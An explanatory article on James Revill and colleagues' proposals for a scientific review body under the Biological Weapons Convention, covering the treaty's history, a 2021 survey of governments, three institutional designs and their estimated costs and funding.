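# James Revill's case for a science and technology review mechanism in the Biological Weapons Convention

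## How the treaty follows science now, and where Revill finds it wanting

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in 1975, and 183 countries had joined by 2021. James Revill, who heads the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, has argued since about 2010 that these countries need a more systematic way to follow the life sciences. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. It examines how member countries might set up a review mechanism, a standing arrangement for assessing scientific and technological advances relevant to the treaty.

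### A broad ban with few institutions behind it

Article I of the treaty defines a biological weapon by intent. A country may keep a pathogen or toxin for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify; otherwise the material is a banned weapon. A laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing it by the tonne for no peaceful reason violates the treaty. Because the definition names no organisms or techniques, it also covers those invented after 1972. The US Department of Defense had already told a congressional committee in 1969 that scientists could probably make a new infective microorganism within five to ten years, according to The Trench's *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…* (2021), an analysis on a disarmament blog.

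The BWC has few institutions to support its ban. Its chemical counterpart has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a director-general, a scientific advisory board and an annual conference that can decide by majority vote. The BWC has no director-general and no system for verifying that its members comply. States parties instead exchange information about their biological activities, an arrangement that Shearer, Potter and colleagues examine in *BWC confidence-building measures*. The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in Geneva, had three staff when Revill and his co-authors wrote, and states parties must renew its mandate and budget every five years.

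For several years, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added verification and a permanent organisation to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* identifies China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of a traditional approach, whose supporters still blame that rejection for most of the treaty's weaknesses.

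### How science reaches the treaty's meetings

The treaty's only duty to review science comes from Article XII, which required one conference, five years after entry into force, to examine how the treaty was working and "take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The 1980 conference fulfilled this duty, but states parties have kept holding Review Conferences about every five years, where they decide by consensus.

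Article XII does not specify a method, so the committee that prepares each conference has had to choose one. *Implications of Bioscience and Technology Advances for the BTWC* (McLeish, 2011) traces how the practice changed. For the 1980 conference, the committee asked the treaty's three depositary governments, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, to write a joint background paper. For several later conferences, it invited any country to submit its own review. From 2006, the conference secretariat compiled national submissions and material from international organisations into a single document.

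Most of these papers listed advances under technical headings, in no apparent order of importance. Others described a country's own research, and some countries said they had nothing to report. McLeish found no sign that the conferences set aside time to discuss any of it. People who had attended told her project that delegates took up science only when they considered whether Article I still covered everything. That question was unlikely to produce a surprising answer because the BWC's definition is so broad.

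After the protocol talks failed, states parties opened a second channel, an intersessional process of meetings between Review Conferences. Experts met in the summer, and a formal Meeting of States Parties (MSP) followed towards the end of the year. Science became a regular part of the programme in 2011. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a new programme, so the MSP settled one in 2017. It included an annual Meeting of Experts devoted to science, known as MX2.

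Even so, decisions on scientific developments come slowly. Experts may discuss a new technique at MX2 in August and the MSP may note their report in December, but states parties have never agreed that the MSP can take substantive decisions. Iran has consistently opposed the idea, as The Trench recounts. Any conclusion therefore waits for the next Review Conference, where it needs consensus. The pandemic caused further delay, pushing the 2020 expert meetings back by a year and the Ninth Review Conference into 2022. That conference could not agree on an article-by-article review of the treaty, which UNIDIR's *What's Next?* calls disappointing but not surprising.

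### Revill's argument from 2010 to 2021

Revill wrote his doctorate at the University of Bradford on the evolution of the BWC, then held a research fellowship at the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons. His UNIDIR staff profile lists him as head of its work on weapons of mass destruction and space security.

His first paper on the reviews, written with Caitríona McLeish of the same group for a Pugwash workshop in Geneva, dates from December 2010. Pugwash is an international network of scientists and officials concerned with arms control. In *Reviewing science and technology in the context of the Biological Weapons Convention*, McLeish and Revill (2010) saw a consensus emerging among some governments and non-governmental organisations that the review process should change, but little agreement on what to change, how, who should do it, or for what purpose.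 With a Review Conference less than a year away, they urged states parties to start working on those questions soon.

The two returned to the subject at the Pugwash workshop of December 2011 with *So you want to do 'something' on science and technology reviews*, and again five years later. McLeish and Revill (2016), in *Keeping up with the scientists*, held that states parties must improve the framework for reviewing science if they are to protect and implement the treaty. (Revill's book on "peer review", *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2012), deals with a different matter, namely how countries might examine one another's implementation of the treaty.)

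The 2021 report reads as a long attempt to answer the questions that McLeish and Revill left open in the 2010 paper. Its authors compared 20 advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 experts, reviewed past proposals and surveyed governments.

Revill and colleagues accept that the intent-based definition keeps the treaty comprehensive whatever scientists discover, but they are concerned that scientific advances could affect the treaty in other ways. New techniques could change how useful biological weapons look to a government that had dismissed them as unreliable. They could also undermine export controls, which work by restricting the sale of particular goods. McLeish had noted ten years earlier that laboratories could already order whole genes, and more recently whole genomes, over the internet. Other advances would help the treaty by making outbreaks easier to detect and contain,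 or by giving countries more to gain from cooperating in peaceful biology. A review limited to whether Article I still applies will miss all of these effects.

The conclusions of scientists who met in Warsaw in September 2015 fit this argument. The Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a summary of that meeting, records no development that fell outside the treaty, but it does record that the technical barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had eroded significantly since 2011. A Review Conference that considered only the first finding could have reported that there was no problem.

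The 2021 report adds a set of figures to show how far the field has grown and spread.

| Indicator (biotechnology) | 1990 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 492 | 3,519 |
| Countries publishing academic articles | 31 | 113 |
| Authors publishing | 664 | 14,652 |
| Institutions with publishing authors | 298 | 3,993 |
| Patents granted (estimate) | 4,945 | 25,290 |

The authors call these numbers illustrative and give a source only for the patent counts, the World Intellectual Property Organization. The publication counts must be based on a narrow definition of biotechnology, since McLeish, using UNESCO data, had put the world's output in biology at 84,102 papers for 2008 alone. Part of the twenty-two-fold rise in authors also reflects bigger research teams, since the table's figures work out to about 1.3 authors per paper in 1990 and about 4.2 in 2018. A count of papers also cannot separate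 work that matters for weapons from other research.

The rise from 31 countries to 113 is the most important figure for Revill's case. In 1980 three governments could plausibly write the background paper for everyone, but that is much harder to defend now that research is under way in so many places. The spread is uneven, however. McLeish's maps of scientific authorship between 2000 and 2010 showed that synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, was still concentrated in Asia, Europe and the United States, while work on vaccines and disease surveillance reached much further into Africa and Latin America. A country's stake in a review probably depends on which of these fields its scientists work in.

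### The shortcomings, and who identified them

Revill and colleagues' main criticism of the arrangements that existed in 2021 is that they left too little room for experts to discuss, in a focused and in-depth way, what new science means for the treaty. For detail, they cite a list of ten shortcomings from the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies, and reproduce it in a footnote.

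The list came out of a one-day roundtable in April 2016 of technical experts, science advisers and other interested parties from 13 countries. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016), the summary of the event, presents the points as ones participants raised, not as agreed findings. Some participants thought the existing meetings had been useful because they put scientists and diplomats in the same room. The participants were judging the programme of 2012 to 2015, when science was one item on the agenda of a general Meeting of Experts and MX2 did not yet exist.

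Several participants complained about the agenda. States parties chose the topics at a Review Conference and kept them for five years, so a technique that emerged in the second year had no obvious place. Participants also wanted more guidance on how each meeting should handle its sub-topics. The 2017 mandate for MX2 eased the first problem by including a catch-all item for any other relevant development, but it did less to provide that guidance. Revill and colleagues doubt that anyone could draw focused questions from so broad a mandate without narrowing it first.

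The two sources agree most closely on how limited expert exchange is. Roundtable participants described discussions with little interaction, and they found it hard to get invited scientists to address the implications of their work for the treaty. An expert can give an excellent talk on gene editing and still leave delegates unsure whether they need to act. Somebody has to connect the science to the treaty, and that is hard to do in a short slot in a crowded meeting.

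The IAP list also included too much input from non-specialists and too much policy in what should have been technical sessions. Participants thought technical discussion could harm policymaking too, since prolonging it can be a way to put off a political decision. They also thought scientific work was getting lost in the general business of the Meeting of Experts, and suggested a separate meeting with a separate report. MX2 provided the separate meeting, but it was still a meeting of government delegations, so creating it could not by itself keep policy out of the technical discussions.

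Much of the outside science reaches Geneva through side events, the informal sessions that academies and universities organise around the official programme. The University of Sussex's list of Revill's publications, *James Revill*, includes one such event, a workshop on pathogenicity (how microbes cause disease) that he prepared with Katherine Bowman and Nancy Connell for the Meeting of Experts in August 2014. The roundtable's participants said that a shortage of money limited what side events could contribute, and that the findings were hard to bring into the treaty's formal work. A delegation that missed a session might never learn what the speakers concluded.

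Finally, states parties raised specific questions and got no answers. This looks like the hardest problem to fix, because it follows from the treaty's lack of institutions. At the OPCW, the director-general puts questions to the scientific board and passes its advice to governments. Nobody in the BWC has that job, and nobody researches answers between the annual meetings, which last a few days. A longer or better-run MX2 might have deepened the discussion, but it would not have filled either role. Participants added that it was hard to tell from the treaty's formal work what advice its members needed.

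Governments already knew about these problems. Argentina proposed a "periodic evaluation" of science at the first Review Conference in 1980. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany asked for a group of scientific experts, and in 2001 the European Union called for a scientific advisory panel. Twelve Latin American countries proposed regular meetings of governmental experts in 2006. Before the 2011 conference India wanted an annual agenda item, the United Kingdom a task group, South Africa an open-ended committee, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand a working group. More papers followed in 2016 and 2019, some with detailed designs, and negotiators have been working on the idea again since 2022.

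Disagreement over the form of the body explains only part of this record. The Trench judged in 2021 that governments could probably bridge their differences over format and money, and that it would be harder to stop other disputes from blocking agreement on the principle. Decisions under the BWC are also fragile, since each Review Conference can decline to renew what the previous one created. The failed protocol gives some support to this pessimism. Its drafters were planning a full organisation with verification powers, but after years of negotiation their final text still left a scientific advisory board as an option for a later conference.

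## The choices any review body must settle

Revill and colleagues used four methods to work out what kind of review body states parties might accept. They compared 20 advisory bodies, including those of the World Health Organization (WHO), NATO and the European Union, and interviewed 19 experts with experience of such bodies. They also reviewed past BWC proposals and sent an anonymous online survey to all 183 states parties, following up by email and telephone, mostly with diplomatic missions in Geneva.

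Of the 42 governments that answered, 17 were from the Western Group, 7 from the Eastern European Group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, the three blocs in BWC diplomacy. A few sent conflicting answers from different departments, and the authors had to ask them for a single set.

The authors acknowledge that the survey results are not statistically significant. Governments chose whether to reply, and those that cared about the subject were probably more likely to. Western countries gave two-fifths of the answers, well above their share of the treaty's membership. Even a larger sample could miss a determined opponent, and because the BWC decides by consensus, one is enough to block a proposal. The survey was anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the most likely opponents are among the 42 governments that replied or the 141 that did not. The survey is more useful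 for showing where interested governments disagree and whether they divide along bloc lines.

### Purpose and audience

Thirty-nine of the 42 governments called a review mechanism important or essential, but they wanted it for different reasons. All 41 that answered the question on subject matter wanted it to cover the risks of new science. Large majorities also chose compliance with the treaty (38), the benefits of new science (37) and national implementation (35), meaning the laws and controls countries adopt at home. Fewer chose assistance to countries facing a biological attack (25).

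The clearest split between the blocs concerned Article X, the treaty's provision on cooperation in peaceful biology. Sixteen of 17 Non-Aligned respondents thought the mechanism should cover it, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents and, by subtraction, 5 of 7 Eastern European ones. Earlier proposals had divided in a similar way. The United Kingdom wanted experts to assess how new science affects the treaty's operation, while Iran stressed sharing know-how and technology.

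One body could do both jobs, though it would need a wider range of experts. A respondent suggested reviewing risks every year and matters such as national implementation every five years.

The 2022 Review Conference changed this choice by deciding to develop two mechanisms, one for science and one for cooperation under Article X. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a steering group for cooperation would coordinate with the science body to identify discoveries that open new avenues for cooperation. The science body would then no longer have to meet the Non-Aligned countries' demand alone, but it could not ignore cooperation either. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) reports the views of an expert group convened on the question by the International Science Council,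 a non-governmental organisation of scientific unions and academies. The group held that a single science body must be ready for any scientific question policymakers need answered, including questions about cooperation and verification.

States parties have discussed the audience much less. In the survey, 39 of 41 respondents considered national technical experts an important or essential audience, and 34 of 39 said the same of diplomats in Geneva. These readers need different documents, since a specialist in a health ministry can use a long technical report that would be of little help to a diplomat preparing for a meeting. One interviewee recalled that authors at another advisory body had found it difficult to know who they were writing for.

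### Who sets the questions

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board so that the OPCW's director-general can give member states specialised advice, as OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication* (2019) explains. The director-general puts questions to the board and responds to its reports, and governments receive both the reports and the responses (OPCW 2018). Forman and colleagues value these responses because in them the director-general points out which findings bear on current policy debates.

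The BWC cannot copy this arrangement because it has no director-general. It also cannot follow the International Criminal Court, whose scientific board takes its priorities from the prosecutor's strategic documents, because the BWC has no suitable documents of that kind. Revill and colleagues therefore list five ways to choose topics, which states parties could combine.

| Who would choose topics | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
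|---|---|---|
| The annual MSP | Can respond to new developments each year | Governments must identify issues, frame answerable questions and agree on them at the meeting |
| The Review Conference | Can give the body an overall mandate | Urgent developments may wait up to five years, and agreement depends on consensus |
| An intermediary body | Can add topics between meetings and help word the questions | Governments must first agree on who sits on it |
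| The chairs of the MSP and MX2, with the ISU | Flexible, and can turn governments' concerns into scientific questions | May require a scientific post in the ISU |
| The experts in the review body | Flexible, and likely to produce questions that science can answer | May be politically unacceptable |

One respondent warned that the choice of topics "must not be subject to 'veto'", because a veto would undermine the mechanism. Revill and colleagues raise this danger about Review Conferences, but it applies equally to the MSP, which also works by consensus. A government that dislikes a topic, perhaps because the science touches on its own military research, could block it at either meeting.

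Survey respondents did not clearly prefer any one group for setting priorities. Thirty-three of 37 thought it important or essential that states parties help to set them, and 33 of 39 said the same of the experts. Support for the chairs of MX2 (30 of 40) and the MSP (27 of 40) was a little lower. A combined approach has precedents. Both the European Union's scientific advisers and the managers of their support unit can propose topics, and the OPCW board has suggested subjects that working groups later took up.

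Forman and colleagues put more weight on speed, warning that topics fixed once a year or once every five years may not keep pace with the science. This is a reason not to rely on the MSP or the Review Conference alone. They also report that only 12 states parties and the Non-Aligned group submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences. If governments had to propose every topic, a few well-resourced countries would probably supply most of them.

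Someone must also check that scientists can answer the questions. Critics once described the OPCW board as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only appeared technical. The European Union's advisers prepare a scoping paper before they start work, partly to avoid this problem. For the BWC, Forman and colleagues suggest that the chair and vice-chairs of the science body review each request and give feedback. They also suggest that governments explain why they want the advice and how they plan to use it.

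Forman and colleagues also propose that scientists rank topics by scoring each one from 1 to 5 against some or all of ten criteria, including urgency, potential for weaponisation, potential benefits and the feasibility of regulation. Scoring would make the reasons for a choice easier to see, but the choice would still not be purely scientific. Whether a technology can be regulated depends partly on what governments are willing to do, and Forman and colleagues do not say how much each criterion should count.

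The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) describes a trial of part of the process. A large online meeting in November 2023 discussed artificial intelligence and the life sciences, and narrowed the subject for a smaller group that met in Trieste in February 2024. The organisers concluded that each stage added to the discussion. But they had chosen the topic and invited the participants themselves, so the trial did not test the step where governments are most likely to disagree.

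### Who sits on the body

Advisory bodies elsewhere range from seven members to an open door. This selection comes from the comparison by Revill and colleagues:

| Body | Members | Who selects them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union Chief Scientific Advisors | 7 | The advisers' support unit |
| WHO Malaria Vaccine Advisory Committee | 12 | A WHO department director |
| International Criminal Court Scientific Advisory Board | 16–18 | The Office of the Prosecutor |
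| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 | The director-general, from national nominations |
| UN Environment Programme Scientific Advisory Panel | 28 | The secretariat |
| UN climate convention's scientific advisory body | Open to all member states | Each state sends its own participants |

Small groups are cheaper and easier to run. The European Union settled on seven advisers because research suggested that odd-numbered groups work better and that fewer than five people could not cover enough science. Its advisers also have 20 support staff. Revill and colleagues think a group of fewer than ten would lack geographical and disciplinary range.

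An open meeting can bring in far more specialists and spread knowledge to more countries, but it is harder to keep technical when governments may send whomever they like. Participants who change from year to year have less time to learn what the treaty requires. A fixed group of about 25 people can build up that knowledge but cannot cover every subject relevant to biological weapons. Forman and colleagues want access to experts in fields including gene editing, epidemiology, artificial intelligence, forensics, engineering and ethics, and to people who can explain science to diplomats.

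Survey respondents favoured limited over open participation by 23 to 12, and a group of 10 to 30 was especially popular. Western and Non-Aligned countries were each divided on this question. Some governments evidently accept either approach. Sweden, for example, co-sponsored a proposal for an open process in 2016 and another for a 21-member forum in 2019. For others it is a matter of principle, and one respondent wrote that every state party has the right to take part in any discussion under the treaty.

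The difference between a small board and an open meeting may also be smaller in practice. The OPCW board brings in guest speakers, holds joint workshops with outside scientists and leads temporary working groups. Hotchkiss and Clapham of the OPCW describe these groups as a mix of board members and outside experts who examine one subject, often over two years. With enough outside experts involved, a small board begins to resemble an open one, and an open meeting is unlikely to attract experts from all 183 countries.

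Someone has to choose the members of a fixed group. An official or a secretariat does this for all the limited bodies in the table, but the BWC has no obvious equivalent. Respondents wanted members to have technical expertise (39 of 41) and to represent different regions (37 of 40). Research on WHO committees has found that these aims can conflict when a field has only a few specialists worldwide. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a simple formula of seven members from each regional group, although the groups differ in size.

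National nominations can also narrow the pool of candidates. Some WHO committees instead invite experts to apply, and Forman and colleagues suggest that BWC governments could run similar open calls at home before naming their candidates. Governments would still make the choice, but less well-connected scientists would have a chance. The organisers of the Trieste trial put scientific credentials ahead of nationality and balanced the group across the UN's five regions instead of the BWC's three blocs. They could draw on about 150 national academies, a network the ISU does not have.

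Length of service raises a similar trade-off between experience and new ideas. OPCW board members serve three years and can extend once. In 2009 the director-general had to grant five of them an exceptional extension to avoid a serious gap in expertise. Twenty-four of 40 survey respondents preferred terms of three to five years for a BWC body. Staggered terms would prevent all the experienced members from leaving at once.

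The interviewees disagreed about who should be chair. Some thought the post required scientific standing, while others put more weight on political influence or skill in running meetings. Forman and colleagues firmly favour scientists as both chair and vice-chairs, because they will preside over scientific discussions.

Revill returned to several of these questions on 20 August 2026, when he moderated a lunchtime event in Geneva during a session of the treaty's Working Group. According to the announcement, UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026), the event would focus particularly on topics, consensus and composition. UNIDIR's account of the discussion (2026) presents the OPCW board as a useful model for membership, with rotating terms and an informal balance of regions and genders. This supports the 2021 findings, but it is not fully independent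 confirmation, because Revill moderated the event and one of the speakers, Anne-Sophie Stevance, had co-written the International Science Council's paper, which itself draws on the 2021 study.

### Keeping members independent

Most of the safeguards that Revill and colleagues asked about in the survey were popular. Thirty-one of 39 respondents supported explicit instructions to keep to technical matters. Twenty-six wanted members to declare that they would act independently, and 24 wanted declarations of competing interests. Just under half supported a check on members' technical credentials, which would require a decision about who should carry it out.

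Other bodies already use such measures. The European Union's advisers must declare conflicts of interest, and members of one WHO committee may not seek or accept instructions from governments. The OPCW's 25 board members serve in a personal capacity.

Formal status may not be enough, however. Revill and colleagues cite Smallwood (2010), who observed in the doctoral thesis *Truth, science and chemical weapons* that some OPCW board members had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations. The observation is more than 15 years old and does not establish that these relationships distorted the board's advice. It is still relevant to the BWC because governments would nominate the experts, and many of the best-qualified candidates probably work in state laboratories. One interviewee thought that government and industry scientists could take part if nobody unduly influenced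 them.

By August 2026 negotiators had long agreed that experts would act as individuals, but they were still arguing about conflicts of interest. Richard Guthrie covered the discussion in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from Geneva. Some delegates feared that declarations of interests would be ineffective without a penalty for omissions. Others asked whether the country that nominated an expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, replied that experts take them seriously because a false one can damage their reputation and future funding.

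That is a reasonable answer for commercial interests, but it works less well for political ones, because a scientist employed by a defence ministry can declare the job and still feel pressure to support the ministry's position. Working practices may help more. At Trieste the organisers gave participants personal name tags instead of country nameplates and barred anyone from attributing remarks to individual speakers. A chair can also steer discussion back to the evidence, and a carefully worded question gives members less reason to defend a national position.

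### Disagreement and advice

Most of the bodies in the 2021 comparison work by consensus. Interviewees said these bodies generally reach it, even on divisive subjects, though the chair sometimes had to adjust the wording or ask members to look at the data again. The UN Secretary-General's former scientific board used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see an anonymous summary of the group's views after each round. This lets them change their minds without doing so publicly.

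Of 40 survey respondents, 24 wanted the review body's report to include minority views if its members could not agree. Eighteen supported a procedure for narrowing differences and 16 supported voting (respondents could choose more than one answer). Governments that otherwise agree on little had already backed recording disagreement, in Russia's 2016 proposal and the 2019 plan from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

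Forman and colleagues warn that in a forum as political as the BWC, governments may judge a minority view by the nationality of the scientists who hold it. The 2021 study does not include this warning. Forman and colleagues therefore favour making firm recommendations only where the experts agree. Where the experts differ, the report would explain what remains unresolved without identifying anyone's nationality. It could also state how confident the group is in each finding, as climate assessments do.

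UNIDIR reports that speakers at the August 2026 event considered a transparent record of dissent legitimate and often more useful than the alternative. A report can record dissent and keep members anonymous if it sets out the arguments without names. But anonymity would be hard to protect in a committee of 25 people whose membership is public, especially if some of them talk to their delegations. If the whole report needs consensus, a single member can also block the text that records the disagreement. Negotiators had not resolved this in August, when the Working Group's chair set the role of consensus aside for later discussion.

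In the survey, 37 of 38 respondents rated recommendations as an important or essential output. But Revill and colleagues point out that scientists may not know the political context well enough to make policy recommendations, and that it is unclear how states parties would use them. National policy also depends on cost, law and politics, which a scientific panel cannot settle for 183 countries.

The demand may be weaker than it looks. All four types of written output in the survey won support from more than four-fifths of respondents, but respondents didn't have to choose between them. When the survey asked about the body's mandate, only 32 of 42 governments selected recommendations, while 36 selected analysis. At least five governments must therefore have rated recommendations highly as an output without including them in the mandate. Perhaps they had something modest in mind, such as advice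 to watch a particular technique.

The OPCW's experience suggests that advice can be useful without telling governments what policy to adopt. Forman and colleagues describe a 2016 question about variants of the same chemical that differ in the mass of some atoms or in how the atoms are arranged in space. The board's answer led the United Kingdom to change how it implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it identified no new weapon. A BWC body would probably receive fewer such questions. The chemical treaty lists substances, so a technical answer can settle whether a rule applies, whereas the BWC's ban depends on intent.

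Much of a BWC body's influence would therefore depend on how well it explains the science. In the 2021 survey, 37 of 40 respondents wanted briefing papers and 36 supported side events with time for questions. Speakers at the 2026 event also recommended short briefs and informal briefings for diplomats, and agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory. Forman and colleagues also suggest that governments report back on what they did with the advice, so that states parties could make later requests more precise.

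## Three designs and what each would cost

Revill and colleagues combined these choices into three designs, which they offered to states parties without formally recommending one. In each design, a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each regional group, lead the work, and the ISU gains a full-time post to support them. The designs differ mainly in who attends, how often participants meet and who turns the science into advice.

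### The limited-participation model

Every five years, the Review Conference would set topics for a fixed group of 20 to 30 experts nominated by states parties. Between conferences, the chairs of the MSP and MX2 could add topics with the ISU's help. The group would meet in Geneva for a week to discuss the science, then return for three days to draft a technical report for national experts and diplomats in Geneva. The report would include any minority views, and recommendations where appropriate. Members would elect their own leaders and serve at most two three-year terms.

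The design loosely follows the OPCW board and resembles two earlier proposals. In 2016 Russia suggested a Scientific Advisory Committee of 20 people. The regional groups would appoint them for five years, and the committee would meet once a year for five days. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum of 21 people, also with five-year terms and an annual five-day meeting. The ISU would keep a roster of up to 20 more specialists from each regional group to give the forum more expertise.

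A fixed group cannot cover every subject, so Revill and colleagues conclude that it would need a similar roster or temporary working groups. Russia's plan allowed working groups only if they cost states parties nothing extra, so the groups would probably have depended on donors.

Another weakness is that if a Review Conference ended without agreement, as in 2016, the group might start the cycle with only the topics the two chairs added. MX2 existed only because states parties had agreed to hold it.

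### The open-ended model

Any interested state could send one or two experts at its own expense. The Review Conference would set a general mandate, and individual governments could then put questions to the chair of the MSP. The chair, with the ISU and the meeting's leaders, would decide which questions were suitable and, where appropriate, agree a scoping paper. The experts would meet in Geneva for one week a year and finish their report online. States parties and their technical experts would receive the report, again with recommendations where appropriate and a record of any disagreement.

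Three papers from 2016 proposed versions of this model. The United States wanted one annual meeting, supplemented by email and teleconferences, and suggested a limit of one or two experts per country to keep the body manageable. The United Kingdom wanted government experts, led by a scientist chosen by states parties, to meet for a week each spring to answer questions from the MSP. Finland, Norway and Sweden also favoured open participation and wanted the body to produce concrete recommendations. The president of the 2016 Review Conference included an open body in the draft decisions, but the conference could not agree on a programme of work.

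The model is most likely to have problems during drafting. A large group would have to agree on a text online after its members had gone home. Revill and colleagues also expect the turnover of experts to make workable recommendations harder to develop. The model also gives a lot of responsibility to the chair of the MSP, who would appoint the group's leaders and help filter its questions.

### The hybrid model

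The hybrid would begin with a week-long open meeting, perhaps alongside an international scientific conference. Government nominees would attend with selected experts from outside government. An ISU official would write a factual report of the meeting and send it to states parties and a committee of 20 experts. The MSP chair would choose the committee's members from national nominations. The committee would turn the report into short briefing materials, work out what the findings meant for the treaty and make recommendations where appropriate. Its leaders would then present the results at a dedicated session of the MSP.

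There is a precedent in chemical disarmament. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held workshops before the first Review Conferences of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Smallwood found that the resulting reports heavily influenced the OPCW board's advice.

Revill and colleagues see room to combine a small board with an open meeting, because the two may differ less in practice than on paper. UNIDIR reported in September 2026 that negotiators had since taken up a hybrid as their proposed design.

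A hybrid has more steps, however, and each can cause delay. Two meetings, a translated report and briefing materials would all have to be finished before the MSP at the end of the year. Revill and colleagues do not say who would choose the topics in this model. They also leave the first report to one ISU official, although survey respondents were keener on the secretariat organising meetings than on it contributing technical content.

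### What the estimates include

The 2021 study gives an annual estimate for each model, which the authors describe as illustrative.

| Item | Limited | Open-ended | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and subsistence, one-week meeting | $93,000 (25 members) | $82,400 (20 sponsored experts) | $77,400 (20 sponsored experts) |
| Travel and subsistence, three-day meeting | $73,150 (25 members) | None | $73,150 (25 members) |
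| Two members' trip to the MSP | None | None | $4,858 |
| Meeting rooms | $6,160 | $3,850 | $6,160 |
| Translation | $44,200 | $44,200 | $49,725 |
| Full-time ISU post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| **Total** | **$405,090** | **$319,030** | **$399,873** |

The ISU post, at the mid-level UN professional grade of P4, is the largest item in every column. It makes up 47 per cent of the limited and hybrid totals and 59 per cent of the open-ended one. If the limited group drafted its report online instead of holding a second meeting in Geneva, its total would fall to $329,630, only $10,600 more than the open-ended model.

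The open-ended model looks cheapest partly because most of its travel costs fall on national budgets. The estimate covers only 20 sponsored experts from low- and middle-income countries, at $4,120 each. If governments sent another 21 experts at the same price, counting their travel would erase the model's whole cost advantage over the limited one. The hybrid's open meeting would have similar uncounted costs.

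The $5,217 gap between the limited and hybrid models is too small to justify choosing one over the other. The text describes a hybrid committee of 20, but the table's costs are for 25. Correcting this lowers the total to $385,243. The table also lists $5,000 less for the 20 sponsored experts than the open-ended estimate does, apparently for the same week in Geneva. Using the higher figure as well brings the hybrid total to $390,243.

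The limited model's total depends just as much on the size of the group. At the same cost per person, it would come to $371,860 with 20 members and $438,320 with 30. The hybrid is therefore cheaper than a limited group of 25 but more expensive than one of 20.

None of the totals includes interpretation, which could cost more than anything in the table. Participants in IAP's 2016 roundtable heard that a dedicated staff member would cost about as much as four days of meetings with simultaneous interpretation. Based on the 2021 salary figure, such meetings would cost about $47,000 a day, or $236,000 for a five-day week. These estimates are rough because the comparison and the salary figure are five years apart, and the roundtable summary does not give the grade of the post.

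Even so, interpretation could change the ranking. A committee of 20 or 25 might agree to work in one language, but government nominees in an open meeting would find that harder. With a week of interpretation, the open-ended model would cost about $555,000, well above the cost of a limited group without interpretation.

The estimates also leave out the working groups that the limited model would probably need. At the table's rates, bringing ten outside experts to Geneva for three days would add about $29,000. The travel figures do not look too low, since Revill and colleagues allow $73,150 for 25 people to spend three days in Geneva, and the OPCW spends about $45,000 on each meeting of its 25-member board.

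### Who would pay

Revill and colleagues calculate that many states parties would pay less than $100 a year if they shared the cost through assessed contributions, the compulsory payments that fund the treaty. Under the limited model, any country with a share below about 0.025 per cent would pay less than $100.

The BWC adapts its scale from the UN's regular budget scale, in which shares range from 0.001 to 22 per cent. Before any adjustment for the BWC's slightly smaller membership, countries would pay between about $4 and $89,000 a year. The UN also caps each least developed country's share at 0.01 per cent, or about $41 here. The claim therefore holds for dozens of countries, and most of them would still pay less than $100 if interpretation doubled the bill.

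Even a small budget increase can meet political resistance. The Trench's *Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube* reports that Spain blocked a modest increase to expand the ISU at the end of the 2011 Review Conference, even though the European Union had a common position, one of its members was chairing the conference, and Spain had raised no objection in earlier consultations. Governments may also pay late. CBW Events reported that delegates discussed in August 2025 whether governments in arrears should lose access to the planned mechanism for cooperation, but reached no conclusion.

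In the 2021 survey, 20 of 40 respondents preferred a mix of assessed and voluntary contributions, while 10 wanted voluntary contributions alone. That option was more popular among Non-Aligned countries than in the other blocs. Interviewees with experience of other advisory bodies warned that voluntary funding makes long-term planning difficult. One said that an uncertain budget had made it very hard for the UN Environment Programme's scientific panel to bring people together. Relying on a few donors could also let them influence which subjects the body examined.

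The OPCW avoids some of these problems by paying for its board's ordinary sessions from the regular budget and for extra events, such as workshops, from a voluntary trust fund. A BWC body could similarly fund its annual meetings from assessed contributions and its working groups from donations. Participants in the 2016 roundtable considered a similar arrangement.

Of 40 respondents, 33 supported funding meetings and 27 supported funding institutional support, but only 17 would pay for the travel of experts from low- and middle-income countries, and 14 for the travel of all experts. This is a problem for the limited model, which relies mainly on assessed contributions and spends $166,150, or 41 per cent of its total, on members' travel and subsistence. If governments had to pay for their own members, poorer countries might nominate fewer people, making the group less representative.

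Respondents also disagreed about staffing. Of the 40, 17 wanted an additional full-time ISU post, 8 a part-time one and 7 a dedicated secretariat, while 5 thought the existing three staff could manage. Making the post half-time instead of full-time would save about $94,000 a year, more than cancelling the limited model's second meeting would save. Some roundtable participants had suggested using consultants for technical reviews, or relying on a capable chair. Either would be cheaper, but would still leave the BWC without a permanent member of staff to follow the science between meetings.

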